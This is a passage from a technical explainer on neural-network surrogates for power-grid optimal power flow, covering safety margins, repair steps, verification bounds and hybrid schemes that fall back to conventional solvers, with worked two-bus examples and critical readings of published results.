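With either margin, the networks produced no violations in the tests or in the search over the whole domain. The paper's abstract reports a cost loss below 0.19% and a speed-up of up to 228 times, but the first figure comes from the network with the 3% margin and the second from the one with the 7% margin, where the cost loss was 0.41%.

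The time saved matters mainly when operators study many possible scenarios. Pypower took an average of 123 milliseconds per dispatch on the 118-bus grid, so it would need about two minutes for 1,000 scenarios, while the neural network would need less than a second. Zhao and colleagues describe 1,000 scenarios in five minutes as a typical task, and Pypower could also meet that limit on a grid of this size.

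### Which of these claims have proofs?

If the solver's upper bound on the violation in the last search is no larger than the margin, the finished network satisfies every DC-OPF limit at every demand in the domain. This guarantee holds regardless of how the program found the weights.

However, the training loop is not guaranteed to produce such a network. Zhao and colleagues prove that it succeeds after enough rounds, but they assume that each retraining keeps the network within the limits around all the worst inputs found so far, which ordinary training may fail to do. Similarly, if the method for choosing the network's size succeeds, the size is proven sufficient, but a failure may only mean that the program did not find better weights. The extra costs are averages over test samples, so an individual dispatch could cost much more.

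The proofs also apply only to linear constraints. With nonlinear ones, a solver may stop at a local optimum. It could then overestimate the largest admissible margin and underestimate the network's worst violation, and both mistakes are dangerous. Like any proof based on DC-OPF, the proofs do not cover the AC grid.

### A margin for AC power flow

In *Learning to Pursue AC Optimal Power Flow Solutions with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ajeyemi, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived a margin for the full AC equations by giving the network a simpler task. Their network controls equipment such as solar inverters on a local distribution grid. It predicts a small change in each device's active and reactive power rather than a finished dispatch, then receives new voltage measurements and predicts the next change.

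The network imitates an exact rule called the safe gradient flow, which solves a small optimisation problem at every step. The rule lowers the cost but lets any voltage V rise no faster than β(V(max) − V), where V(max) is the voltage's upper limit and β is a positive constant that engineers choose. The permitted rate of rise therefore shrinks as the voltage nears its limit, and a voltage already above the limit has to fall.

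The network copies this rule with some error. Let ε be the largest difference between its output and the rule's, and let γ be the most that a unit of this difference can change the voltage. The error can then push the voltage up at a rate of γε, while the rule pulls it down at β times the excess over the limit. The two balance when the excess is γε/β. The full estimate of the largest violation also includes the measurement error n and the error E of a linear voltage model used in training:

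n + 2E + γε/β

E counts twice because the proof converts real voltages into the linear model's voltages and back. If engineers tighten the voltage limits by this amount before training, the real voltages should stay within the original limits. The same reasoning gives a margin for line currents.

The researchers tested the method on a 20 kV grid with 93 buses, using demand and solar data at ten-second intervals. They monitored the voltage at ten buses, where the permitted range was 0.95 to 1.05 pu. Without a margin, the voltage briefly rose slightly above 1.05 pu, but with tightened limits it stayed within the range throughout. Each step took the network 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 116 milliseconds for the exact rule and 771 for a full AC-OPF solution. A second network, which predicted the AC-OPF solution directly, had the lowest cost because it cut back less solar power, but it caused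 more overvoltages, so its lower cost came from breaking the limits, as in the two-bus grid.

The numbers in this test do not fully support the guarantee. The formula requires the largest value of ε over the whole training region, but Ajeyemi and colleagues used 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, the mean squared error on test samples. Its square root, 0.0013, is the typical error, and the largest error may be much greater. The effect could still be small, because the highest value of γ was 0.0982. With β = 1, for example, an error would have to be almost 80 times the typical one to add 0.01 pu to the violation. A verified bound on the network's error would establish how large the effect can be.

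The linear voltage model matters more. The researchers estimated E at about 0.01 pu and assumed no measurement error. With these values, the formula requires a margin of about 0.02 pu, which gives limits of 0.97 and 1.03 pu. The reported limits are 0.9604 and 1.0396 pu, so the margin was only 0.0104 pu, about half of what the formula requires. The proof also assumes that the controller adjusts continuously while demand stays constant, but in the test the controller acted every ten seconds while demand and sunshine changed.

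### When the grid has no room

A margin works only if the amount the network needs is no larger than the amount the grid allows. In the two-bus grid, raising the highest demand from 120 to 130 MW increases the margin the network needs from 10 to 12.5 MW and reduces the largest margin the grid allows from 20 to 10 MW. The two are equal at a highest demand of 128 MW, and beyond that no margin can make this network safe. A more accurate network, with a weight of −0.9, would need only 5.6 MW at a demand of 130 MW. At 140 MW, however, the line and the slack generator are both at their limits, which leaves no room for error.

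The largest admissible margin can be small. On the 30-bus grid, it is 7.0% for loads of up to 130% of their default values, and including higher loads could only reduce it. For AC-OPF, Ajeyemi and colleagues found that in every scenario they tested, the problem still had a solution with tightened limits. They did not calculate the largest margin for which a solution exists across a whole domain.

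An equality constraint cannot have a safety margin. Generation must match demand exactly, and this requirement can't be tightened to leave room for error. In DC-OPF, the slack generator absorbs the error, and its own limits can have a margin. A network that predicts AC voltages leaves a mismatch between generation and demand that tighter voltage limits do not remove.

### What a margin costs

A margin protects against rare inputs, but the grid pays for it at ordinary ones. With the 10 MW margin, the two-bus network produces these results:

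| Demand (MW) | Flow on the line (MW) | Correct cost ($/h) | Cost with the margin ($/h) | Extra cost ($/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| 80 | 72 | 1,600 | 1,840 | 240 |
| 100 | 76 | 2,600 | 2,720 | 120 |
| 120 | 80 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 0 |

The margin adds no cost at 120 MW, the demand that made it necessary, because the network's error uses up the whole margin there. The added cost is highest at 80 MW, where the line could be full but carries only 72 MW. If demand were spread evenly between 60 and 120 MW, the margin would raise costs by an average of $100 an hour, or 4.5%, which is about $876,000 a year.

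The percentages were lower on the larger test grids. In the 2020 experiments, the costs of networks with a 7% margin were 0.28% to 1.94% above the optimum. The highest figure, on the 200-bus grid, was $747 an hour, or about $6.5 million a year at the same load levels. Part of the extra cost comes from ordinary prediction errors, since it was already 0.95% with a 0.5% margin.

Better training can offset some of the cost. On the 118-bus grid under heavy load, the 2021 network with a 3% margin produced dispatches that cost 0.19% more than the optimum. The penalty-trained network without a margin produced dispatches that cost 0.21% more after repair. On the 300-bus grid, the figures were 0.03% and 0.08%, respectively.

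A uniform percentage can also be wasteful because it gives a large line a large margin even if the network predicts that line's flow well. Zhao and colleagues left separate margins for each limit to future work. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set margins from recent errors, but its guarantee allows a chosen rate of failures.

### Reserves and security margins

Grid operators already pay for unused capacity every hour. They hold generating capacity in reserve in case a power station fails, and they keep line flows low enough that losing one line won't overload the others. This is why the operator in NERC's example has to act while the line is still well within its rating.

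Operators can size these margins from a list of possible failures. A power station cannot lose more than its full output, and a power flow calculation gives the new line flows after each outage. A neural network's errors have no known limit unless engineers verify one. The errors can also last longer than a typical emergency, because they recur until the inputs change.

An operator could let the existing reserve absorb the neural network's errors, but the reserve would then not be fully available when a power station fails. Keeping a separate margin for those errors takes up more of the grid's capacity. Suppose the generator at bus B must hold 15 MW in reserve, so it can supply only 45 MW in normal operation. At a demand of 120 MW, the line has to carry at least 75 MW. The largest admissible margin therefore falls from 20 to 5 MW, which is less than the 10 MW the neural network needs.

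Operators also cannot assume that a large neural network error is unlikely to coincide with an equipment failure. A failure can change the layout of the grid, and a neural network trained on the old layout may make its largest errors then.

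## Can a bad output be repaired before it is used?

A safety margin has to cover a neural network's worst error, so it restricts the grid's operation even when the output is good. A repair step instead checks each proposed dispatch against the grid's limits and changes it only if necessary. The fastest repairs guarantee only some of the limits, while those that cover every limit either take longer or can fail.

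### Clamping each output to its limit

Clamping replaces any value above its maximum with the maximum and any value below its minimum with the minimum. It only compares each output with its limits, so it takes negligible time. Clamping guarantees that quantities the network sets directly, such as a generator's output, stay within their limits, but it doesn't guarantee this for quantities that result from them.

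In the two-bus grid, the line carries exactly what the cheap generator produces, so clamping the network's output from 88 MW to the line's 80 MW limit removes the overload. At a demand of 120 MW, this raises the slack generator's output from 32 to 40 MW, well below its 60 MW limit, so the repair works. If the slack generator could produce only 35 MW, the same repair would replace the line overload with a 5 MW overload of the generator. No repair could succeed in that case, because the line and the slack generator together could supply only 115 MW.

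Clamping can also fail when a permitted dispatch exists. Suppose bus B has a third generator that produces up to 30 MW at $80/MWh, and the network sets its output to zero. The three generators could meet the demand with 80, 5 and 35 MW, but clamping doesn't find this dispatch. It leaves the third generator off because zero is within that generator's range.

### Scaling all generators to restore balance

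Proportional response spreads a shortage or surplus over all generators. Let pᵢ be the predicted outputs, already clamped to their limits, and D the total demand. If the outputs add up to less than D, each generator increases its output by the same fraction of its remaining capacity:

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ + η·(pᵢ(max) − pᵢ), with η = (D − Σpᵢ) / (Σpᵢ(max) − Σpᵢ)

If they add up to more than D, each generator gives up the same fraction of the output above its minimum:

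p̃ᵢ = pᵢ − η·(pᵢ − pᵢ(min)), with η = (Σpᵢ − D) / (Σpᵢ − Σpᵢ(min))

*End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) proves that the repaired output always meets demand and respects every generator's limits, provided that the generators can supply the demand. When the original output falls short, the repair raises each generator by the same fraction η of its unused capacity. Because η lies between 0 and 1, no generator exceeds its limit, and η is chosen so that the increases add up to exactly the missing amount.

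This guarantee does not cover line limits. In the three-generator example, clamping leaves outputs of 80, 0 and 32 MW, 8 MW short of demand. The remaining capacities are 20, 30 and 3 MW, so each generator raises its output by 8/53, or about 15%, of its remaining capacity. The outputs become 83.0, 4.5 and 32.5 MW, and the line is overloaded by 3 MW. An engineer could avoid this by treating the line limit as a limit on the cheap generator. But in a grid with many paths, each line's flow depends on many generators, so no single generator limit can replace the line limit.

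Chen and colleagues treat line limits as soft constraints, with a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt of overload. They based their penalties on the prices that MISO, a large US grid operator, uses in its markets.

They built a second repair for reserves, which shifts output from generators that are too heavily loaded to hold their full reserve to generators with spare capacity. For example, two 100 MW generators, each able to hold up to 50 MW in reserve, must meet a demand of 110 MW and together hold 80 MW in reserve. If the network predicts outputs of 15 and 95 MW, the first can hold 50 MW in reserve but the second only 5 MW. Shifting 25 MW from the second to the first gives outputs of 40 and 70 MW and reserves of 50 and 30 MW. The researchers proved that this repair meets the reserve requirement whenever any dispatch can.

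Both repairs need only simple arithmetic for each generator, so a modern processor should need well under a millisecond even for the 4,092 generators of one test grid. Because the formulas are simple, the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the network's weights affects the repaired output. The network then learns to produce outputs that are cheap after repair. According to Chen and colleagues, adding a repair only after training takes more computing time and loses significant accuracy. Their networks, for grids of up to 30,000 buses, trained in under an hour.

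Proportional response works less well for AC power flow because generators must supply line losses as well as demand, and those losses change with every adjustment.

### Projection to the nearest permitted point

Projection covers all the limits at once. It takes the network's output ŷ and finds the permitted dispatch y closest to it:

minimise ‖y − ŷ‖, subject to all balance equations and limits

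In the three-generator example, the network's outputs are 88, 0 and 32 MW, and the nearest permitted dispatch is 80, 5 and 35 MW. That dispatch also happens to be the cheapest, although projection does not take cost into account.

For DC-OPF, projection is a linear or convex quadratic problem, so a solver reliably finds the answer if a permitted dispatch exists. But projection can be slow because it has the same constraints as the OPF that the network was meant to replace, and Van Hentenryck notes that solving it for every input may take too much computation. The network therefore saves the most time when few of its outputs need projection, which is why the networks with larger safety margins were faster on average.

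The set of permitted dispatches in AC-OPF is non-convex, so the solver may stop at a point that is only locally the nearest, or find no permitted point at all. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, used projection mainly for training. Their network starts from a DC-OPF solution and predicts the generators' voltages and corrections to their outputs. A nonlinear solver then looks for a nearby dispatch that satisfies every AC limit, and training reduces the distance between the network's prediction and that dispatch.

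The network was tested on grids with 118 and 9,241 buses. Once trained, it can run with an ordinary power flow calculation instead of the projection. This version was 40 times faster than a conventional solver and its solutions cost less than 1% more, but it left average violations of about 10⁻⁴ in the paper's units. An engineer who needs every limit met exactly has to keep the slower projection.

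### Bisection towards a safe interior point

If engineers know one safe dispatch for the present demand, they can repair a bad output without a solver. A program repeatedly halves the line between the safe dispatch and the network's output, testing the midpoint each time. If the midpoint is permitted, the program continues with the half nearer the network's output, and otherwise with the half nearer the safe dispatch. It keeps only points that have passed the test, so it always ends with a permitted dispatch, even if the permitted set is non-convex. Ten halvings locate the result to within a thousandth of the distance between the two dispatches.

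Suppose the safe dispatch in the three-generator example is 70, 20 and 30 MW. The first midpoint puts 79 MW on the line and passes. The next three fail at 83.5, 81.3 and 80.1 MW, and the fifth passes at 79.6 MW, with the other two generators producing 9.4 and 31.1 MW. This costs about $3,894 an hour, compared with $3,750 for the projected dispatch, because the search moves towards a point chosen for safety rather than cost.

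The hard part is finding a safe point for every demand. If the permitted set is convex and bounded, gauge mapping can build such a point into the network's output layer, so that every output is permitted.

Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026), in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*, produced a certified safe point for nonlinear power flow on local distribution grids. Their network sets the active and reactive power of solar inverters. An earlier method had used a second neural network to propose the safe point, but nothing guaranteed that its proposals were safe. Zhu and colleagues constructed theirs in two stages:

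- They replaced the nonlinear equations with a stricter convex set of constraints. Every dispatch that satisfies the stricter set also respects the real current and voltage limits.
- They expressed the safe dispatch as a linear formula in the loads and the available sunshine. An optimisation program chose the coefficients in advance, so that the formula satisfies the stricter constraints throughout the declared range while staying as far from them as possible.

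During operation, evaluating the formula takes one matrix multiplication, and the remaining computation is a bisection search. The guarantee assumes that loads and sunshine stay within the declared range and that the grid matches the model, which has no loops and the same load on all three phases.

The researchers generated conditions within 25% of nominal values and used 1,000 of them for testing. The next table compares their method with projection by a conventional nonlinear solver, applied to the same network.

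| | 33 buses, 7 solar units | 129 buses, 28 solar units |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs within limits before repair | 87.2% | 69.4% |
| Within limits after either repair | 100% | 100% |
| Time for projection | 89.4 ms | 158.8 ms |
| Time for bisection | 3.2 ms | 7.1 ms |
| Gap from the optimum before repair | 1.71% | 3.19% |
| Gap after projection | 1.89% | 3.37% |
| Gap after bisection | 1.95% | 3.72% |

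Most of the gap came from training the network with penalties for violations, and the repair added little. Without those penalties, the gap was only 0.08% on the smaller grid and 0.43% on the larger one, but far fewer outputs respected the limits (47.7% and 8.8%). Zhu and colleagues do not report results for the network trained without penalties and then repaired by bisection, so it is unknown which combination of training and repair gives the smallest gap.

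### Correction with a power flow calculation in the loop

The published AC-OPF work described here includes no certified safe point of this kind for transmission grids, which have loops. The usual approach is to run a power flow calculation on the neural network's generator settings, check the result, adjust the settings and try again.

A single power flow calculation ensures that the physical equations hold, but it does not enforce the operating limits. In *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) build such a calculation into the network and penalize violations during training. They report violations close to zero, but this does not guarantee that there will be none. Another method, DC3, follows the calculation with a fixed number of corrective steps, and violations can still remain afterward.

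In October 2026, Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, tested a repair that continues until every limit is met or it has used 40 power flow calculations. Each round has four steps:

1. Clamp the generators' power and voltage settings to their ranges.
2. Run the power flow. If it does not converge, the repair has failed.
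3. Check all generator, voltage and line limits. If every limit holds, accept the dispatch.
4. Otherwise, combine the violations into one number ψ, the square root of the sum of their squares, and change the settings u by −ψ·∇ψ/‖∇ψ‖².

Here ∇ψ is the rate at which ψ changes with each setting, after scaling megawatts and voltages to comparable sizes. The formula gives the shortest step that would remove all violations if the grid responded linearly. In the two-bus grid, ψ is 8 MW and changes by 1 MW for every megawatt of cheap output, so a single step brings the output down to 80 MW. AC power flow is nonlinear, so the repair usually takes more than one step.

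The researchers trained three existing types of neural network for a 14-bus grid, on cases where each load was within 10% of its base value. They tested each network on 1,000 cases from that range and 1,000 from each of four kinds of unfamiliar conditions. The table shows how often the outputs stayed within every limit before repair.

| Test conditions | DeepOPF | PINN | FSNet |
|---|---|---|---|
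| As in training | 100% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Extreme weather | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Light load | 0% | 0% | 94.6% |
| Demand shifted between regions | 50.9% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| Heavy load | 79.2% | 0% | 99.9% |

The repair corrected all 6,688 bad outputs, and none reached the limit on power flow calculations. Averaged over all cases, including those that needed no repair, the time per case was 64 to 70 milliseconds, compared with 220 milliseconds for the conventional solver.

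These results come from one very small grid, and the method is not proven to converge, because its step formula has guarantees only for convex problems and AC power flow is not convex. By the rule of three, 1,000 successes in one kind of condition still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The repair also does not account for cost, and the repaired dispatches cost 1% to 10% more on average than the best of five runs of the conventional solver, depending on the neural network. The 10% figure is for FSNet, and most of that extra cost was present before repair.

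### Larger grids and changing topologies

Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UNION*, published in August 2026, tested a similar repair on much larger grids. UNION is a single neural network trained on seven grids, including a 4,492-bus model of South Korea's transmission system. It predicts generator power and voltage settings, and a power flow calculation for the current layout of lines provides the rest. If the result breaks a limit, the repair can take four actions:

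- If a generator exceeds its reactive power range, hold it at its limit and let its voltage change.
- If the slack generator is outside its range, share the excess among the other generators according to their spare capacity.
- If a bus voltage is outside its range, change the voltage settings of nearby generators.
- If a line is overloaded, shift output between generators according to their effect on that line.

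After each change, the program runs the power flow again. It keeps the change if all limits are met or if the total violation has fallen by a set proportion. Otherwise it halves the change and tries again. The repair fails if no change reduces the violation enough or if the program reaches its iteration limit.

Park and colleagues tested 2,000 cases per grid, with demand within 10% of nominal. The table gives the share of dispatches that met every limit. The last column shows the same repair applied to CANOS, an earlier neural network for AC-OPF.

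| Grid | UNION before repair | UNION after repair | CANOS after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 72.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 118-bus | 72.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,354-bus | 0% | 100% | 98.2% |
| 2,312-bus | 0% | 96.95% | 19.95% |
| 3,970-bus | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 4,601-bus | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| 4,492-bus (Korea) | 46.2% | 100% | 100% |

On the 2,312-bus grid, UNION satisfied 99.92% of individual constraints before repair, averaged over seven constraint types, but every dispatch violated at least one and needed repair. The repair failed in 61 of the 2,000 cases for UNION and in about 1,600 for CANOS, so its success depends on the output it starts from. UNION's remaining violations were on 19 of the 3,013 rated lines and transformers. The repair can adjust only the generators, which have little influence on some of these 19.

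Repairs failed more often after outages. The researchers removed one line or one generator at a time on four of the grids, without retraining the neural network. Repair always succeeded on the two large grids (4,601 and 4,492 buses). On the 57-bus grid, it succeeded in every case after generator outages but in only 74% of cases after line outages. On the 118-bus grid, it succeeded in 70% of cases after generator outages and 95% after line outages. The researchers had excluded two outages that the reference solver could not solve, so a permitted dispatch presumably existed in most of the cases where repair failed.

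The failures also varied in size. On the 57-bus grid after line outages, the remaining voltage violations were typically 0.0023 pu, or about 0.9 kV on a 400 kV network. This grid has only seven generator voltages to adjust, which was not always enough to correct the violations. On the 118-bus grid after generator outages, the typical remaining overload was 0.185 pu at one end of a line and 0.138 pu at the other, or 18.5 and 13.8 MVA on the usual 100 MVA base.

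The most realistic test used 116 hourly snapshots of the Korean grid over five days, with lines and generators going in and out of service. In nine snapshots, the predicted dispatch was too far from balance for the slack generator to make up the difference, so the power flow did not converge and the repair could not begin. The repair succeeded in 78 of the other 107 snapshots, which is the reported success rate of 72.9%. Counting all 116 snapshots, the rate is 67%.

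Brief retraining helped. The researchers solved 20 new OPF cases based on the grid's condition five minutes earlier, which took about 40 seconds, and then retrained the network for up to a minute. The power flow converged for every snapshot, and the repair succeeded in 96 of them. In the other 20 snapshots, the remaining violations were mainly of voltage limits, at buses that the generators could hardly influence. An operator would need another method for those hours, such as a conventional solver.

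On the three largest grids, UNION took 108 to 114 milliseconds, including the final, more precise power flow and the repair, which together took about half that time. The fastest conventional solver in the comparison, running on a GPU, took 0.6 to 1.2 seconds. UNION was therefore 5.5 to 11 times faster, a much smaller speedup than the thousands of times for networks that perform neither a power flow calculation nor a repair. A tenth of a second is fast enough for five-minute dispatch. Feedback controllers that act within seconds use safety filters, which also account for stability when correcting each action.

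### Why a permitted dispatch can still be a bad one

A repair step changes only outputs that break a limit. Suppose the network in the original two-bus grid outputs 30 MW of cheap power when demand is 80 MW. The slack generator supplies the other 50 MW and every limit holds, so the repair step changes nothing. This dispatch costs $3,100 an hour, almost twice the optimal $1,600. Even a perfect repair step therefore sets no useful limit on cost, and operators have to check the cost separately.

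Chen and colleagues found the same problem on larger grids in cost calculations published in 2024. Their networks included clamping and a balancing step, so every dispatch met demand and respected the generator limits. The researchers represented both repairs exactly in the verification problem and found the largest extra cost within about a minute on the 57- and 118-bus grids. On the 1,354-bus grid, with total demand varying by up to 20%, six hours of solving established only that the largest extra cost was between about $579,000 and $236 million. These figures include penalties for overloaded lines, which the repairs do not prevent.

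A repair can also change the dispatch by a large amount, but generators can change their output only gradually. A generator that can change by 2 MW a minute cannot make a 50 MW correction within a five-minute interval. Small corrections to many generators can also add up at the slack generator, as prediction errors do.

Engineers would therefore like to know the largest correction that projection could make. In 2020, Venzke and colleagues calculated a related quantity, the largest difference between any generator's predicted and optimal output. This is an upper bound on the correction, if the correction is measured in the same way, because the optimal dispatch is itself permitted and the nearest permitted dispatch can be no further away. But the bound can be much too high. In the last two-bus example, the prediction is 50 MW from the optimum but needs no correction.

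Tekeler (2026), in *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, a poster from the University of Vermont, addresses the correction directly. The worst-case projection error is

max over demands d, of min over permitted dispatches y, of ‖y − ŷ(d)‖

where ŷ(d) is the network's output. In the two-bus grid it occurs at a demand of 120 MW, where the cheap generator has to come down by 8 MW. In general, the calculation is difficult because every candidate demand has its own projection problem inside the search. Tekeler used duality, a standard way of rewriting a minimisation as a maximisation, to combine the two into a single problem. The Gurobi solver then searched it, with bounds on the network's output from a CROWN-type verifier to narrow the search.

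The solver found the exact answer for grids with 3 and 14 buses. For 37 buses, the best result still had a gap of 55%. Gurobi normally measures this gap relative to the largest value it has found, so if the largest correction found were 100 MW, the true maximum could be as high as 155 MW. Such a bound is valid but applies only to projection. Bisection and proportional response do not look for the nearest permitted dispatch, so their corrections can be larger.

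## When should a conventional solver take over?

A repair step can make a dispatch permitted, but it doesn't limit the dispatch's cost. A conventional solver finds the cheapest dispatch, but running it for every case would make the neural network pointless. The hybrid solver of Klamkin and colleagues runs it only when the neural network's dispatch might cost much more than the cheapest one. One neural network predicts a dispatch, which proportional response then adjusts to meet demand and the generator limits. A second network predicts prices, and a short calculation turns them into a lower bound on the cost of every permitted dispatch. If the adjusted dispatch costs little more than this bound, the hybrid solver uses it. Otherwise, a conventional optimisation solver computes the dispatch from scratch.

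### How prices prove that a dispatch is cheap

The lower bound comes from linear programming duality. Write the problem as minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, where x is the dispatch, c holds the costs, and each row of A and b describes one limit. Give each limit a price yᵢ that is zero or positive, and choose the prices so that Aᵀy = c. Every permitted dispatch then satisfies

c·x = y·(Ax) ≥ y·b

The first step replaces c with Aᵀy. The second holds because Ax is at least b and no price is negative. Since y·b does not depend on x, it is a lower bound on the cost of every permitted dispatch, including the cheapest, and can be computed without knowing which dispatch is cheapest. At the prices that maximize the bound, it equals the optimal cost.

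The duality gap is the cost of the predicted dispatch minus the lower bound. The optimal cost lies between the two, so the predicted dispatch cannot cost more than the optimum plus the gap. Klamkin and colleagues divide the gap by the bound to get a percentage, which can overstate the excess cost but never understate it.

In the two-bus grid, the balance price λ is the cost of serving one more megawatt at bus B, and the line price μ is the saving from one more megawatt of line capacity. A permitted dispatch has g + s = d and g ≤ 80. Adding λ(d − g − s) to its cost therefore changes nothing, and adding μ(g − 80) can only lower it:

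20g + 50s ≥ λd − 80μ + (20 − λ + μ)g + (50 − λ)s

Suppose the second network predicts λ = 49 and μ = 29, where the exact prices with a full line are 50 and 30. The term in g disappears, and the term in s becomes s itself, which cannot be negative, so every permitted dispatch costs at least 49d − 2,320 dollars an hour. The table applies this bound, with a tolerance of 2%, to the network trained with a 10 MW safety margin.

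| Demand (MW) | Cost with the network ($/h) | Lower bound ($/h) | Gap | Optimal cost ($/h) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,840 | 1,600 | 15.0% | 1,600 | Run the solver |
| 100 | 2,720 | 2,580 | 5.4% | 2,600 | Run the solver |
| 120 | 3,600 | 3,560 | 1.1% | 3,600 | Accept |

At 120 MW, the network's dispatch is optimal, but the predicted prices are slightly wrong, so the test proves only that the dispatch is within 1.1% of the optimum.

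Less accurate prices lead to unnecessary solver runs. At a demand of 70 MW, the network's dispatch costs $1,400 an hour, which is optimal. Prices of 49 and 29 give a bound of $1,110 and a gap of 26%. The line has spare capacity at this demand, so the correct prices are 20 and 0, which give a bound of $1,400 and no gap. The second network therefore has to learn how prices change with demand, but its mistakes can never cause the program to accept a dispatch outside the tolerance.

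The bound is valid even when the prices leave a negative term. With λ = 51 and μ = 29, the remaining terms are −2g − s. This sum is lowest when both generators are at their maximum, 100 and 60 MW, so the program uses those values. At a demand of 100 MW, the bound is $2,520, which is lower than before.

Unlike a verified bound, the calculation needs no declared input domain, because it uses the demand and limits of the case at hand. If hot weather reduces the line's limit to 75 MW, the engineers enter 75 instead of 80 and the proof holds for the new limit. The networks may predict worse dispatches and prices under unfamiliar conditions, and then the solver runs more often.

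### How often the solver runs

Klamkin and colleagues tested the hybrid on three grids with 240,000 demand patterns each, enough for 10,000 scenarios for every hour of a day. They trained the networks to bring the gap below 1%. For comparison, they solved every case with HiGHS, an open-source solver, and assumed that 24 processors could share the work perfectly. They added line limits to the solver's problem only when a solution violated them, which cut the solving time on the largest grid by a factor of about 250.

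The paper does not report the share of cases that went to the solver, but the running times allow an estimate. On the 9,241-bus grid with a 1% tolerance, the hybrid took about 0.77 seconds, of which the networks needed 0.64. The remaining 0.13 seconds is about 0.02% of the 711 seconds the solver needs for all the cases, which implies about 40 rejected cases if they were of average difficulty.

| | 1,354 buses | 2,869 buses | 9,241 buses |
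|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone, all cases | 90.8 s | 199.7 s | 711.2 s |
| Networks alone, all cases | 0.03 s | 0.09 s | 0.64 s |
| Speed-up, 0.5% tolerance | 1.9 times | 50 times | 64 times |
| Speed-up, 1% tolerance | 1,783 times | 388 times | 925 times |
| Speed-up, 2% tolerance | 2,164 times | 1,799 times | 1,113 times |
| Estimated share solved, 0.5% tolerance | 53% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Estimated share solved, 1% tolerance | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

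The tolerance has to be chosen before training. Training towards 1% does not reward the networks for shrinking a gap that is already below 1%, so a 0.5% tolerance sent about half the cases on the 1,354-bus grid to the solver. When the researchers trained the networks to minimise the average gap instead, the hybrid was 168 times faster than the solver at 0.5%, but only 589 times faster at 1%.

The speed-ups compare networks on a high-end GPU with a solver on ordinary processors. They also exclude the 28 to 70 minutes of training, which is worthwhile only if engineers reuse the networks for many batches.

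### A small cost gap can hide an overload

The proof requires a permitted dispatch, but proportional response does not enforce line limits. The hybrid therefore treats these limits as soft by adding a penalty to the dispatch's cost for each megawatt of overload. It then compares the total with the bound. Klamkin and colleagues set the penalty at 150,000, which equals $1,500 per megawatt if they use the usual 100 MW base.

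In the two-bus grid, this penalty would expose almost any overload. At a demand of 100 MW, a 2% tolerance is about $52 an hour, which equals the penalty for an overload of 0.035 MW. But the tolerance grows with the total cost of running a grid, while the penalty per megawatt stays the same. On a grid that costs $1 million an hour, 2% is $20,000, which equals the penalty for an overload of about 13 MW on a single line, so the program could accept a dispatch with that overload as near-optimal.

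Engineers can add a separate rule that rejects any dispatch that would overload a line, though it doesn't check voltages. The rule takes almost no extra time to run, because the program already calculates every line flow to work out the penalties. The fallback solver's output needs the same check, because that solver also uses soft limits, which penalize overloads but don't forbid them.

### Average speed and the deadline

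The 925-fold speed-up applies to a large batch and may make no practical difference for a single dispatch. On the 9,241-bus grid, the solver averaged about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, so an operator who needs one such dispatch every five minutes can run the solver. The hybrid is useful for large studies, where it cuts 12 minutes of computing to less than a second.

A rejected case takes the networks' time plus the solver's. The networks need only milliseconds, so the total is slightly longer than the solver's time alone. To tell whether a single decision will meet its deadline, engineers need to know how long the solver's slowest run takes, which the average speed-up does not show.

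For a batch, the number of rejections matters too. If an operator wants all 240,000 results for the 9,241-bus grid within five minutes, the hybrid can send no more than about 42% of the cases to the solver. The estimated shares of 0.02% to 1.5% are well below that limit, but they are averages over a wide range of demands. A heatwave could push most of the scenarios into a range where the networks perform badly.

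The two-bus grid shows how rejections can cluster. With prices of 49 and 29, the 2% rule rejects the network's dispatch at every demand between 80 and about 115 MW. If demand stays in this range all day, the solver runs for all 288 dispatches. An operator with only enough computing power to run the solver for the average share of dispatches would run out when the grid is under stress.

### When the solver is late or fails

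Solvers for DC-OPF are reliable, but solvers for AC-OPF can be slow or fail. Taheri and Molzahn (2026), in *Not All Warm Starts Help*, ran the widely used solver IPOPT on 19 grids with 5 to 30,000 buses. It failed on one grid, which had 8,387 buses, when run from its normal starting point. Solving the largest grid took 165 seconds on a laptop, more than half of a five-minute interval.

Every failed run in the tests stopped at the 300-iteration limit without establishing that no solution existed. The operator therefore does not know whether a few more iterations would have helped or whether no permitted dispatch exists.

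What to do next depends on why the program rejected the network's dispatch. If every limit holds and only the cost is too high, the operator can use the dispatch anyway. At a demand of 100 MW in the two-bus grid, the gap proves that this costs at most $140 an hour more than the optimum, or less than $12 for a five-minute interval. If the dispatch breaks a limit, the operator needs another source for a safe one:

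- **The last safe dispatch.** If the cheap generator was at 80 MW, it can stay there while the slack generator follows demand. This works for any demand from 80 to 140 MW. At 75 MW there would be a surplus of 5 MW, and after a line failure the old dispatch may no longer be safe.
- **A simpler model.** A DC-OPF solver can supply generator outputs when the AC-OPF solver fails. The operator then has to check voltages and reactive power with an AC power flow calculation.
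- **A precomputed action.** In the two-bus grid, setting the cheap generator to 60 MW is safe at every demand in the input domain, because the slack generator can supply the remaining 0 to 60 MW. It costs up to 37.5% more than the optimum.
- **A human operator.** People can use information that the model lacks, such as a phone call from a power station. They need time, though, and cannot set hundreds of generators by hand every five minutes.

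The precomputed action is the only one of the four that engineers can prove safe in advance, provided the grid is still in a condition they planned for. The linear formula that Zhu and colleagues start their repairs from would also work as a precomputed action on a local distribution grid.

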